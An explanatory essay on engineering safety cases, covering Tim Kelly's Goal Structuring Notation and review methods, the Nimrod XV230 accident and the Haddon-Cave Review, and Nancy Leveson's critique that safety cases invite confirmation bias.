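# Criticisms of safety cases and the replies from Tim Kelly's methods

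## What a safety case is and how Kelly's method builds one

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The system may be a reactor, an aircraft, a medical device or a railway's operating procedures. Its developer or operator normally prepares the case, and a regulator or customer examines it before allowing the system into service. British nuclear, offshore, rail and defence authorities have required safety cases for decades, and the practice has spread to car makers and medical-device firms.

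Safety cases have also drawn heavy criticism. The two best-known critics are Charles Haddon-Cave, who reported in 2009 on the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published a critique in 2011. They argue that safety cases turn into paperwork, that they lead their authors to look only for evidence that the system is safe, and that nobody has shown they work. Much of the reply comes from Tim Kelly and his colleagues at the University of York, who had made some of the same complaints in the 1990s.

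### Why British industries adopted safety cases

Three accidents did the most to shape the British rules. In 1957 one of the plutonium-production piles at Windscale caught fire and burned for several hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the fire led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, although the Act did not at first cover the Windscale complex. A 1965 Act requires every nuclear plant to have a licence, and Wilkinson (2002) notes in *Safety Cases* that one standard condition of the licence is an adequate safety case.

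In 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough and killed 28 workers. That accident and a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy two years later led to a European directive and then to British regulations in 1984, which required manufacturers to write a safety report on each hazardous site. These regulations did not apply offshore. In July 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen's public inquiry made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was that every offshore operator should prepare a safety case and submit it to the regulator for acceptance.

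Cullen asked for more than the 1984 regulations had. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explains the difference. Barrell was then head of the Offshore Safety Division at the Health and Safety Executive, the British workplace-safety regulator. An onshore report only had to give certain information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept or refuse the demonstration. Barrell expected operators to understand their own risks better after the exercise, and denied that it was mainly for the inspectors' benefit.

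A move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation lay behind these changes. Prescriptive rules specify the steps or design features that the law requires. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, cites a 1965 British regulation that barred anyone from using a power press after its tools were set until an appointed person had inspected and tested every safety device on it. Goal-based rules set a safety goal and leave the developer to show how it has met that goal. The Factories Act of 1961, for example, required employers to fence securely "every dangerous part of machinery", but left them to work out which parts were dangerous and what sort of fence would do.

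Prescriptive regulation has a respectable record. Wilkinson reports that many people credited the power-press rules with a dramatic fall in accidents, though he thought active inspectors deserved part of the credit and doubted that anyone had studied the matter closely. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) describes prescriptive requirements as a safety argument that a third party has already made, in which the regulator has concluded that whoever meets the rules will be safe to some degree. Kelly objected that the developer sees the rules but not the reasons for them. The developer also usually knows the product better than the regulator does, which is another reason to ask the developer to make the argument.

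The two approaches mix in practice. Wilkinson points out that once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator's own account of its controls becomes binding, and the operator commits an offence if it runs the plant any other way.

### The case and the report

Engineers use "safety case" to mean both an argument and a document, and several of the later criticisms depend on the difference. Kelly's lecture slides, *Introduction to Safety Cases* (2011), distinguish the two. The safety case is the whole justification together with all its supporting material, including test reports, validation reports and design information. The safety case report is the document that summarises the case and refers the reader to the supporting material.

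A team can therefore fill in all the usual headings of a safety case report (scope, system description, hazards, risk assessment and so on) and still give the reader no reason to believe that the system is safe. In 2003 Kelly wrote that it was possible for an organisation to own a document called the Safety Case "and for there to be no safety case". He had often seen this as a reviewer. Developers handed over hundreds of pages of fault trees, which are diagrams that trace a failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, but did little to explain how they related to the safety objectives, so readers had to guess at the argument. In his view, a safety case needs an argument to explain its evidence, and that argument is unfounded if no evidence supports it.

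### Kelly, Toulmin and the Goal Structuring Notation

Kelly first encountered safety-critical software in 1991 as a sponsored student at Rolls-Royce. He joined the University of York as a research student in 1994 and wrote his doctoral thesis, *Arguing Safety* (1998), on how to build and manage safety cases. He later became a professor there and left in 2019. He helped develop the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a diagram, which York has taught to engineers since 1995. He also contributed to the GSN standard and joined a British committee to draft the safety case guidance in ISO 26262, the international standard for safety-related electronics in cars.

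The York group took its idea of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who set out in the 1950s the parts that any argument short of a proof needs. A small example from Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, a conference paper of 1995, is enough to show them. A control system has two "lanes", or channels, and its designers contend that two lanes will meet the safety requirements so long as they fail independently. Toulmin's six parts fit the example like this (the backing and the rebuttal are illustrations added to it):

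- The claim is the conclusion: the system meets its safety requirements.
- The data are the facts in support. Here they are calculations of hardware failure rates and an analysis that looks for any single cause able to knock out both lanes.
- The warrant connects the data to the claim: two reliable lanes that fail independently will very rarely fail together.
- The backing is the ground for trusting the warrant, such as probability theory or the service record of earlier two-lane systems.
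- A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would be false. Perhaps both lanes share a power supply that the analysts overlooked.
- The qualifier is the strength with which the arguer holds the claim, for instance "very probably".

Unlike a deductive proof, a safety argument can have true premises and a false conclusion. Every calculation about the two lanes may be right, and the system may still fail because of something nobody thought to calculate. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, calls most safety arguments inductive because the evidence makes the claim more or less probable but never certain. The University of York's account of the group's influence on industry, *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, instead uses the word "abductive", meaning that the arguer draws the best conclusion the available evidence allows. On either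 description, a fact discovered later may overturn the conclusion.

York's researchers first tried to apply Toulmin's scheme unchanged to industrial safety cases. According to the University of York's *COM04 The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, it did not suit the engineers, who needed to set out their reasoning at several levels of detail. So the researchers created GSN by combining the scheme with a software engineering technique in which analysts break a broad goal into narrower ones.

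The notation has six main elements. A goal is a claim about the system. A strategy is the reasoning that breaks a goal into sub-goals, and a solution is a reference to a piece of evidence. Context defines what the terms in a goal or strategy mean and where they apply. An assumption is a statement the author takes as true without argument, and a justification is a reason for choosing a particular strategy or wording a goal in a particular way.

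Most of Toulmin's parts have a rough counterpart in Goal Structuring Notation: goals correspond to claims, solutions to data, strategies to warrants, and justifications to backing. The notation's standard had no counterpart to the rebuttal until the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) added a way to draw counter-arguments.

### The six steps, applied to an insulin pump

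GSN gives people a notation but doesn't teach them how to construct an argument. Its early industrial users, including Rolls-Royce, got promising results but drew their diagrams inconsistently. Kelly's thesis addressed this with a six-step method for building an argument from the top claim down to the evidence. Hawkins, a colleague of Kelly's at York, applies the method to a simplified example, an infusion pump that gives patients controlled doses of insulin.

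1. State the claim as a proposition. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Both qualifications matter, because the author undertakes to show neither perfect safety nor safety in every kind of use.
2. Define the terms of the claim. The author points to the pump's design document to settle which pump the claim covers, and to the user's guide in the treatment guidelines to settle what counts as routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
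3. Choose a strategy. The author will support the top claim by taking the identified hazards one at a time and arguing that the risk from each is low enough.
4. Define the terms of the strategy. The phrase "identified credible hazards" has just entered the argument, so the author ties it to the hazard log, the up-to-date record of the pump's known hazards and of what the developers have done about each.
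5. Carry out the strategy by writing the new claims it calls for. The log holds three hazards, so the author writes three claims: one about hypoglycaemia, in which the patient's blood sugar falls below the safe minimum; one about hyperglycaemia, in which it rises above the safe maximum; and one about infection from using the pump.
6. Cite the evidence. When a claim is narrow enough for a test result or an analysis to support it directly, the author refers to that evidence and the branch ends there.

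None of the three hazard claims is at that point yet, so the author repeats steps 1 to 5 for each one and keeps breaking claims down until every branch can end in evidence.

In Step 2, the author defines "adequately safe" as a condition that every hazard must meet, so the obvious strategy is to go through the hazards one by one. The condition, "as low as reasonably practicable", is a term of British safety law. As Barrell explains it, an operator may weigh a risk against the time, trouble and cost of avoiding it, and may leave the risk alone only where these would be out of all reasonable proportion to it. The operator bears the burden of proof.

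Kelly used other strategies in an early argument he sketched for a new car braking system. It had three lines of support: that the designers have dealt with the hazards, that the system complies with the law, safety standards and best practice, and that it improves on existing brakes. He noted that the last line needs a baseline, since an improvement can be judged only against specific existing brakes.

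Unlike the pump example, a diagram in Kelly's 2011 slides continues down to the evidence. Its top goal is that a control system is safe. One branch below it covers the hazards, with a claim for each: the developers have eliminated hazard H1, the probability of H2 is below one in a million a year, and the probability of H3 is below one in a thousand a year. A note justifies the stricter figure as the limit for catastrophic hazards. Another branch covers how carefully the team developed the software. The solutions at the bottom of the diagram include a fault tree analysis and a formal verification (a mathematical check of the design).

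### What Kelly said a safety case is for

In the 2003 paper, Kelly wrote that a safety case should give its reader a clear and complete argument, one its author can defend, that running the system in a particular context is "acceptably safe". He put the argument first, and said it has to be clear because the reader is usually an outsider, such as a regulator. He wrote "acceptably" because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and "in a particular context" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong use. As an example, he invited his readers to try arguing that a house brick is safe.

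He kept this definition for many years. The 1995 paper has almost the same sentence, adding that the system should stay acceptably safe throughout its life and decommissioning, and the 2011 slides keep the substance. Because the definition is older than both the Nimrod Review and Leveson's critique, it is fair to judge them against it.

Kelly wrote that safety cases "are there to convince someone" that the system is safe enough. This leaves an opening for the critics, because an engineer trying to convince a regulator has less reason to look for evidence that the system is unsafe than one testing a claim. In Hawkins's 2025 version, the author writes down the pump's top claim to find out whether it holds.

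Kelly always saw uses for a safety argument beyond persuasion. Wilson and colleagues thought in 1995 that a developer who drew the argument out would be more likely to spot a flaw and remove it before the assessors saw it. In Safety Systems' *60 Seconds with…Tim Kelly* (2020), Kelly said that GSN, "when used correctly", had helped people see the weaknesses of their arguments as well as the strengths.

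## The charge that safety cases become paperwork

In 2003, Kelly warned about safety cases that existed only as documents. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had by then been working for two years on a safety case for the Nimrod, an ageing RAF reconnaissance aircraft, and it turned out to be the kind he had described.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. The fire started in a bay low in the fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. A Board of Inquiry concluded that fuel had escaped into the bay and touched a very hot duct.

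The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a London barrister, to examine the wider causes. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, his terms of reference covered the Nimrod's safety case and how safety cases were compiled more generally. He published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

In the Review's executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, and that a leaking coupling was the next most likely source.

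Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft, which gave the ministry a chance to find these flaws. The Nimrod case ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review's figures quoted in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. The ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

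BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the duct, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team signed the work off without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading them at all. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought everyone should have taken as a warning.

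He put much of this down to an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork.

### Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings

The Review also lists twelve faults in military safety cases generally, several of which have the same cause. Haddon-Cave (2017) went through them again in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

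The documents were too long and their language was obscure. They cost more than the risks warranted and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. Some of the padding was deliberate, because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the report what he called a "thud factor".

Outsourcing made this worse. Project teams routinely hired consultants who knew little about operating the aircraft and might never have seen one. The consultants followed a standard format to satisfy a requirement, and in some firms secretaries put the documents together.

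The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had little or no say in its safety case. Operators at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, did not know the safety case existed. Authors who do not talk to maintainers have to rely on old design documents, a practice Haddon-Cave called "archaeology", so they describe the aircraft as it was designed and overlook decades of wear.

The authors also assumed that the aircraft was safe, which was the answer the customer wanted. They argued for that conclusion when they should have asked how each hazard might make the aircraft unsafe.

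Once a safety case was approved, people forgot about it. Auditors checked that it had been produced by the right process and paid less attention to the quality of its contents. The full Nimrod safety case was accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, according to the British Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022).

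Haddon-Cave acknowledged that many of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen had heard similar ones at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, several years before the Nimrod accident. A senior railway inspector told Cullen that having outside consultants write safety cases was "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

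The complaints apply to the nuclear industry as well as the RAF. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints all twelve shortcomings in its guide for inspectors and tells them to read the relevant chapters of the Review. It also lists problems it has met itself. Safety case writers bury the main safety claims in detail, and a "good news culture" leads them to play down difficulties. Sometimes they assume early on, for instance, that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive a fire, and later chapters treat this as fact though nobody has checked it. The guide gives no figures for how common these faults are.

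### Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended that the ministry keep them but rename them "Risk Cases", as a reminder that their purpose is to manage risk. He said they should be Succinct, Home-grown, Accessible, Proportionate, Easy to understand and Document-lite (SHAPED). Each aircraft type would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks. The services or their regulator would write the case in-house, with a major role for front-line crews and maintainers.

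Most of this answers the twelve shortcomings directly. The in-house rule is less convincing as a way to prevent what happened to XV230. In his 2017 speech Haddon-Cave described the Nimrod case as "entirely outsourced", but by his own earlier account the ministry's team did the last phase and rated H73 "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave's new definition is also open to objection. He proposed replacing the one in the military standard with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP" (as low as reasonably practicable). This is shorter, but unlike the standard's wording, it mentions neither argument nor evidence. It is also odd to ask for "confirmation" from authors who already assume that the aircraft is safe.

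### Kelly's seven traps

Researchers at York contributed to the Review. Haddon-Cave reported that he shared the concerns of Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid about safety cases for old equipment. They thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the case that someone should have written when the system was new. They thought it better to start from how people operate the equipment now, find the hazards, and decide which to address first. In their view, the case should include an argument that "the risks are controlled" and identify where they were not yet controlled well enough.

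Kelly had already published a short article on the subject, "Are Safety Cases Working?", in the Safety-Critical Systems Club's newsletter of January 2008. That was sixteen months after the crash and nearly two years before the Review. Haddon-Cave thought many of the people selling safety cases should be made to read it, and he repeated its seven traps:

1. The apologetic safety case. The authors explain away a known flaw ("X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...") so that nobody has to face a redesign.
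2. The document-centric view. The team sets out to produce a document when it needs a compelling argument. Kelly called this "the biggest bear-trap".
3. The approximation to the truth. The authors claim that they have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards and refer the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less tidy.
4. The prescriptive safety case. The work becomes routine and yields a parade of detail that looks persuasive but never adds up to an argument.
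5. Shelf-ware. The document is so hard to use that everyone is happy never to open it again.
6. An imbalance of skills. The organisation has people who can write a safety case and nobody who can challenge one.
7. The illusion of pictures. Readers are so dazzled by a large, coloured, hyperlinked diagram that they trust the argument more than they should.

These cover most of Haddon-Cave's complaints about assumed safety, routine compliance and neglect, but have less to do with outsourcing, cost or the exclusion of operators. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, by researchers at York, had also addressed neglect. It called for engineers to maintain the safety case as a "living argument". It reported that many existing safety cases did not record their assumptions, so nobody could reliably work out which parts of the argument a change to the system would undermine.

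British authorities now use the traps in training and guidance. The Office for Nuclear Regulation reprints them alongside the twelve shortcomings. The armed forces' manual on air system safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on common pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case and the traps in the Review.

The seventh trap is a criticism of Kelly's own notation, GSN. He said that nobody can judge an argument by counting the boxes in its diagram or the colours used. Haddon-Cave told the nuclear engineers that he had seen GSN drawings yards long, barely held up by Blu-Tack. He also warned that GSN could become a self-fulfilling prophecy because its top goal is to prove the system "fault free". He was not quite right about the goal, since the top claim in Kelly's examples is that the system is acceptably safe, and he seems to have confused GSN with fault tree analysis. But an author who starts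 from the claim that a system is acceptably safe can still bend the argument to support it.

The Nimrod accident is poor evidence for or against GSN, because none of this shows that a GSN diagram misled anyone about the aircraft. The RAF did use the notation in those years, since *Annex A to Tornado Safety Case Report* (2004) explains it to readers of the Tornado's safety case. But Haddon-Cave's remarks about outsized GSN charts concern military safety cases in general, and he does not say in the executive summary or the speech that the Nimrod case contained one.

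### Separating risk from confidence

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and two colleagues proposed a way to keep safety arguments short. They thought the problem began with authors usually including anything that could have a bearing on safety, which is almost everything. Claims about how the system controls a hazard were mixed with claims about test procedures and development tools, and readers could no longer follow the argument.

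Their remedy was to write two arguments. The risk argument contains only claims about the system that bear directly on the chain of causes leading to a hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing the risk argument. A small black rectangle on a line of the GSN diagram, called an assurance claim point, shows where each piece of the confidence argument attaches. If the line connects a claim to its sub-claims, the author must explain why the sub-claims are enough. If it leads to evidence, such as a test result, the author must show that the test was suitable and properly run. If it leads to context, such as a list of hazards, the author must show that the context is right.

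The hazard list needs an assurance claim point, which obliges the author to say why the list is complete. Hawkins and colleagues' 2011 insulin pump example lists five hazards, including electric shock and an allergic reaction to the materials. Hawkins's simplified 2025 version lists three and omits both of those. Both are only teaching examples, but a reader could not tell from the shorter diagram that anything was missing.

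A confidence argument must cover the remaining gaps in knowledge as well as the strengths of the evidence. Its author identifies these gaps, which Hawkins and colleagues call assurance deficits, and argues that each is tolerable. Suppose nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops. The author asks how likely an analysis would be to find one, and how badly a loop would damage the rest of the safety argument. If the answers are worrying, the team can run the analysis, restrict how people use the system, or change the design, so the exercise can affect the product as well as the document.

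The method could easily produce more paperwork. In the worked example, the authors consider whether a commercial word processor corrupted the pump's design document. They accept that a large project cannot defend every link in its argument this way, and recommend concentrating on the links that matter most for reducing risk. They report that their risk arguments were clearer and smaller in early use of the method, but offer no measurements.

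### Bringing the operators in

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) present the separation of arguments as a partial response to the Nimrod Review. They describe a third argument, for conformance with standards and regulations, which stops people from treating proof of compliance as proof that the risk has been controlled. They also introduce the operational claim point, which marks a place where the designers' argument depends on what people will do once the system is in service.

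One of their examples is an airliner door with an evacuation chute that should deploy automatically if someone opens the door in an emergency. At the end of a normal flight, the crew switch the door to manual before opening it. Designers can test the chute, but they cannot show in advance that mechanics will maintain it for thirty years or that crews will always remember to switch the door to manual. An operational claim point at each of these places requires the operating side to respond with servicing schedules and independent inspection for the chute, and with training, rehearsal and a second person's check for the switch to manual.

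Not everyone thinks operators need a safety case. In a 2012 paper cited by Fenn and colleagues, Acfield and Weaver preferred bow-tie diagrams, which show the barriers between a hazard's causes and its consequences. Fenn and colleagues reply that people who only check barriers may not understand how each one contributes to safety, and so cannot adapt well when circumstances change. This is plausible, but as of 2024 they had not yet evaluated their own method with designers and operators.

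### What better argument could have done for XV230

If BAE Systems had drawn its safety argument in GSN and fallen into Kelly's third trap, the diagram would have shown a claim that all identified hazards were acceptably mitigated, with a reference to the hazard log. Readers would have had to check the log to learn about the open items, and the ministry's team and QinetiQ did not read carefully.

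Following Kelly's six-step method properly would have made this harder to hide. The branch for H73 would have ended without evidence, in the GSN symbol for an unfinished claim. With 40% of the hazards still open, the diagram would have been full of these symbols, and even someone at the handover meeting who had read none of the reports might have noticed them.

The "Tolerable" rating is a harder test, because the H73 branch would have ended with it. An assurance claim point there would have required the project team to defend the rating, which Haddon-Cave found unrealistic and manifestly inadequate. But the same team would have written the defence, and could have done so complacently. A sceptical reader would still have been needed, which is the problem Kelly describes in his sixth trap.

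Operational claim points might have helped more. The safety of the bay depended on ageing seals, leaks and how crews refuelled in the air, all of which the people at Kinloss knew about. If the argument had required their evidence, they would at least have known that the argument existed. Somebody would also have had an obvious place to record the ruptured duct on XV227.

There were other failures that no method of argument could have prevented. BAE Systems concealed the state of its work, and QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. The project team had given the job to a relatively junior person without proper supervision. The ministry's logistics organisation, which sat above the team, was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and delays to the replacement aircraft kept XV230 flying when it would otherwise probably have been scrapped. GSN does not prevent outsourcing either, since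 a consultant can draw a diagram in a back office as easily as write a report.

### Would a careful safety case have saved the aircraft?

Haddon-Cave concluded that if the safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care, the fire risks would have been identified and dealt with, and the aircraft would not have been lost. Hawkins cites this finding to support the view that safety cases are crucial to safety, provided that people use them effectively.

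The first part of the finding is strong. The duct ran close to the fuel, and BAE Systems had already listed the hazard, so a careful team would surely have seen how serious it was. Whether the ministry would then have paid for a remedy is less certain, given the pressure on its budget, although a clear written warning of a catastrophic fire would have been hard to ignore.

Even if Haddon-Cave was right on both counts, a competent hazard analysis with no safety argument attached might have been enough. His finding is better evidence for careful work than for putting that work into a safety case. The Nimrod safety case also did some harm, because it gave the RAF a signed assurance about an aircraft with an unresolved fire hazard. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. Anyone who counts the accident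 a good safety case would have prevented as evidence for safety cases should also count the false reassurance from the real one as evidence against them.

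## The charge that safety cases invite confirmation bias

Haddon-Cave thought that a careful team would have found the Nimrod's fire hazard. Leveson's objection applies to careful teams as well. She argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't, which they can do without being dishonest.

### Leveson's argument

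In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from around 2011, Leveson argues that a developer can always find an argument and evidence that a system is safe, even if it isn't. People also focus on evidence that suits their goal and interpret it in that goal's favour, so if they set out to prove the system safe, they will build their argument from the reassuring evidence. She concludes that regulators should not certify systems on the basis of an argument for safety.

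Suppose two engineers receive the same file on an insulin pump. One has to show that the pump is safe. She works through the hazard log, finds a test report for each hazard, and treats a borderline result as a pass because the test conditions were harsh. The other has to show how the pump could hurt somebody. He reads complaints about older pumps, asks which materials touch the patient's skin, and wants the borderline test run again. Every sentence in both reports may be true, but someone who reads only the first will not learn about the complaints, because its author had no reason to look for them.

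An independent reviewer ought to catch this, but Leveson doubts that they do. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on an engineers' mailing list about system safety, she wrote that reviewers suffer from the same bias as authors. This is plausible, since a reviewer normally starts from the author's list of hazards and choice of tests. She added that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect. This is an experienced engineer's impression, but it doesn't show that bias caused the errors.

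In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why the system is safe. To counter confirmation bias, she wanted certification to focus instead on "attempting to show that it is unsafe", according to the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which quotes her.

Leveson's slides describe a hazard analysis of a new missile defence system by assessors who were not advocates for it. They used her method, which examines how the parts of a system control one another, to look for ways the system could launch a missile inadvertently. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component was working as intended. The result is impressive, but Leveson offers no comparison with a safety case for the same system, and the method may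 deserve as much credit as the assessors' independence.

### Assurance after the design is finished

Leveson later objected that people put a lot of effort into working out how to assure a system's safety after they have finished designing it. She makes this complaint on her page *Nancy's White Papers*, where she summarises a July 2020 paper on the limitations of safety assurance and GSN and discusses alternatives. In earlier slides, she argued more bluntly that engineers have to build safety in and cannot "certify it in" afterwards.

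Assuring safety late in a project also makes the bias worse. While a design is still on paper, an engineer who finds a hazard can change the drawing. Once the factory is equipped to build the design, fixing the hazard causes delay and expense, so the engineer is tempted to explain it away. Hawkins accepts this, and writes that leaving the safety case until the end increases the pressure to show that the system is safe.

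In a 2021 paper, the York researchers Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conceded part of Leveson's argument, calling the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. They rejected other criticisms for assuming that developers only produce safety cases at the end of development. Developers need not leave them until the end, but many do. A defender of explicit safety arguments, writing in another mailing-list thread, *Measurement + Control*, wished there were fewer retrospective safety cases to support Leveson's position. He admitted that replying that this is not the proper use of safety cases becomes "a weaker cry every time someone does it".

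### Whether a required process avoids the bias

In the 2014 discussion, Les Chambers questioned whether prescriptive regulation, which tells developers what to do, would avoid confirmation bias. Chambers was an engineer who had written the safety case for an environmental control system on an Asian underground railway. He agreed with Leveson that confirmation bias was a natural human failing, but thought it affected every kind of regulation, because a developer always has to report to the regulator and can always choose which facts to include. He asked her how prescriptive rules made this less likely, and whether she could give a real example.

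Leveson replied, without giving an example, that when engineers have to follow a specific process, "that is not subject to confirmation bias". She argued that they do not choose what to tell the regulator or leave out negative evidence.

Another contributor to *NYTimes* answered with his own example. A team meets to analyse the hazards of a road tunnel, as the prescribed standard requires. A consultant, an acknowledged expert on tunnel safety, presents an impressive spreadsheet of standard tunnel hazards. The team could easily adopt his list without looking for other hazards and still have followed the process.

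Leveson's claim is too strong, because people carry out each step of a process and can do so with a closed mind. A weaker version is more defensible. If the rules require a particular test, the developer can't quietly drop it for fear of the result, and the people who wrote the rules had no stake in whether this system would pass.

### Ladkin's doubts about the term

Peter Ladkin, who taught logic and worked with safety assessors at the University of Bielefeld, thought Leveson was misusing the term "confirmation bias". In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) wrote that the term originally meant something narrower. A person acts on a belief, has experiences that fit it, and believes it more firmly for that reason alone. Ladkin's example was the local vicar, who was often late for church and raced down the hill on a bicycle with poor brakes. He kept doing it because no car had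 ever been in the way.

Ladkin thought Leveson had a different problem in mind. An assessor receives hundreds of pages of argument, understands perhaps half of the mathematics, and reads at the end that the system is acceptably safe. Accepting that conclusion is then close to an act of faith. Ladkin agreed that accepting an argument because it is long, and because honest people worked hard on it, is a bias that deserves a name, but he did not want to call it confirmation bias.

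The label "confirmation bias" matters less than he supposed, because Leveson's complaint fits the broader definition in the working group's guidance well. The guidance defines the bias as a tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that confirm what one already thinks.

Ladkin made a better objection the next day, pointing out that assessors face much the same documents whether or not the regulator asks for a safety case. He knew companies that presented the same material about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, who did not call it a safety case, and to regulators who did. He saw no reason why assessors' psychology should differ between the two, and had noticed no difference in the assessors he worked with. This counts against Leveson's claim about reviewers, though it rests on one man's experience. It has less force against her claim about authors,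 who decide what to look for before an assessor sees anything.

### Kelly's review method

Kelly published a step-by-step method for reviewing safety arguments in 2007, four years before Leveson's paper, so it was not a response to her. It deals with the same problem all the same, by giving the reviewer definite work to do besides agreeing. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes a version of it, as did the 2018 edition. The reviewer goes through five steps:

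1. Find the argument. The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. Check its form. Circular reasoning, claims with no support and evidence with no obvious purpose all show up here.
3. Check that the author has explained enough for a reader to follow each inference.
4. Criticise the argument. The evidence may cover only some of the hazards. Two analyses that look independent may rely on the same flawed model, or the tests may be of an earlier version of the software.
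5. Audit the evidence. If the author claims that the team has closed every hazard in the hazard log, the reviewer opens the log and looks.

The reviewer must also look for relevant facts that the author left out, because a good case "cannot be selective in the arguments and evidence it presents". The standard describes this as one of the hardest parts of the work. Any number of facts might be relevant, and only someone who knows the field well will notice that one is missing.

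Such a fact can damage an argument in two ways. It can rebut a claim by giving a reason to think the claim is false. For example, an incident report describing a failure rebuts the claim that the failure has never happened. A fact can also undercut an argument by breaking the connection between a claim and its support. In the standard's example, an observer concludes that a driver is breaking the speed limit because he is travelling at 80 miles an hour. If he is on a private road, his speed no longer supports the conclusion.

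The distinction affects what the developer should do next. Suppose the makers of a pump claim that it never delivers an overdose, and cite a thousand hours of testing. A confirmed overdose in a hospital rebuts the claim, so they must fix the pump or withdraw the claim. Discovering that they tested last year's software only undercuts the claim. The pump may still be safe, but they need to test it again.

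The method works well against lazy reviewing. It does less to correct an author's choice of what to investigate, because the reviewer still starts from the author's argument and needs outside knowledge to notice what it leaves out. Yuan and Kelly later discussed how dialectics (argument between opposing sides) could help with such reviews.

### Drawing the challenges

Version 3 of the GSN standard added a notation for counter-arguments. A challenge is a claim or a piece of evidence with a dashed arrow pointing at its target, which may be any element of the diagram or a link between two elements. If the challenge succeeds, the author puts a cross over the target. People can also challenge a challenge, and if they defeat it, the cross moves from the original target to the defeated challenge.

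The challenger has to aim at the right place. A test result may be perfectly sound and still be irrelevant to the claim it supports, in which case the arrow should point at the link and leave the evidence alone. (The standard is not consistent about its terms. In its section on drawing challenges, it uses "undercutting" for any challenge that cites evidence directly, even evidence that a claim is false. The working group acknowledges the discrepancy and plans to remove it.)

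In the standard's worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody records it, and the target stays crossed out until somebody answers the challenge. The working group also allows a weaker rule, under which a challenge only raises a doubt for the team to resolve. The stricter rule seems to protect better against confirmation bias, because a team that ignores an objection is left with a crossed-out claim.

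The team must then decide how the challenge affects the rest of the argument. If it defeats one of three sub-claims, the claim above may fall, or it may survive on weaker support. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves this to expert judgement and suggests recording the reasons. This gives some leeway to an author who wants the top claim to survive. The notation also can't make anyone look for challenges, although the working group recommends that authors question their own claims as they write.

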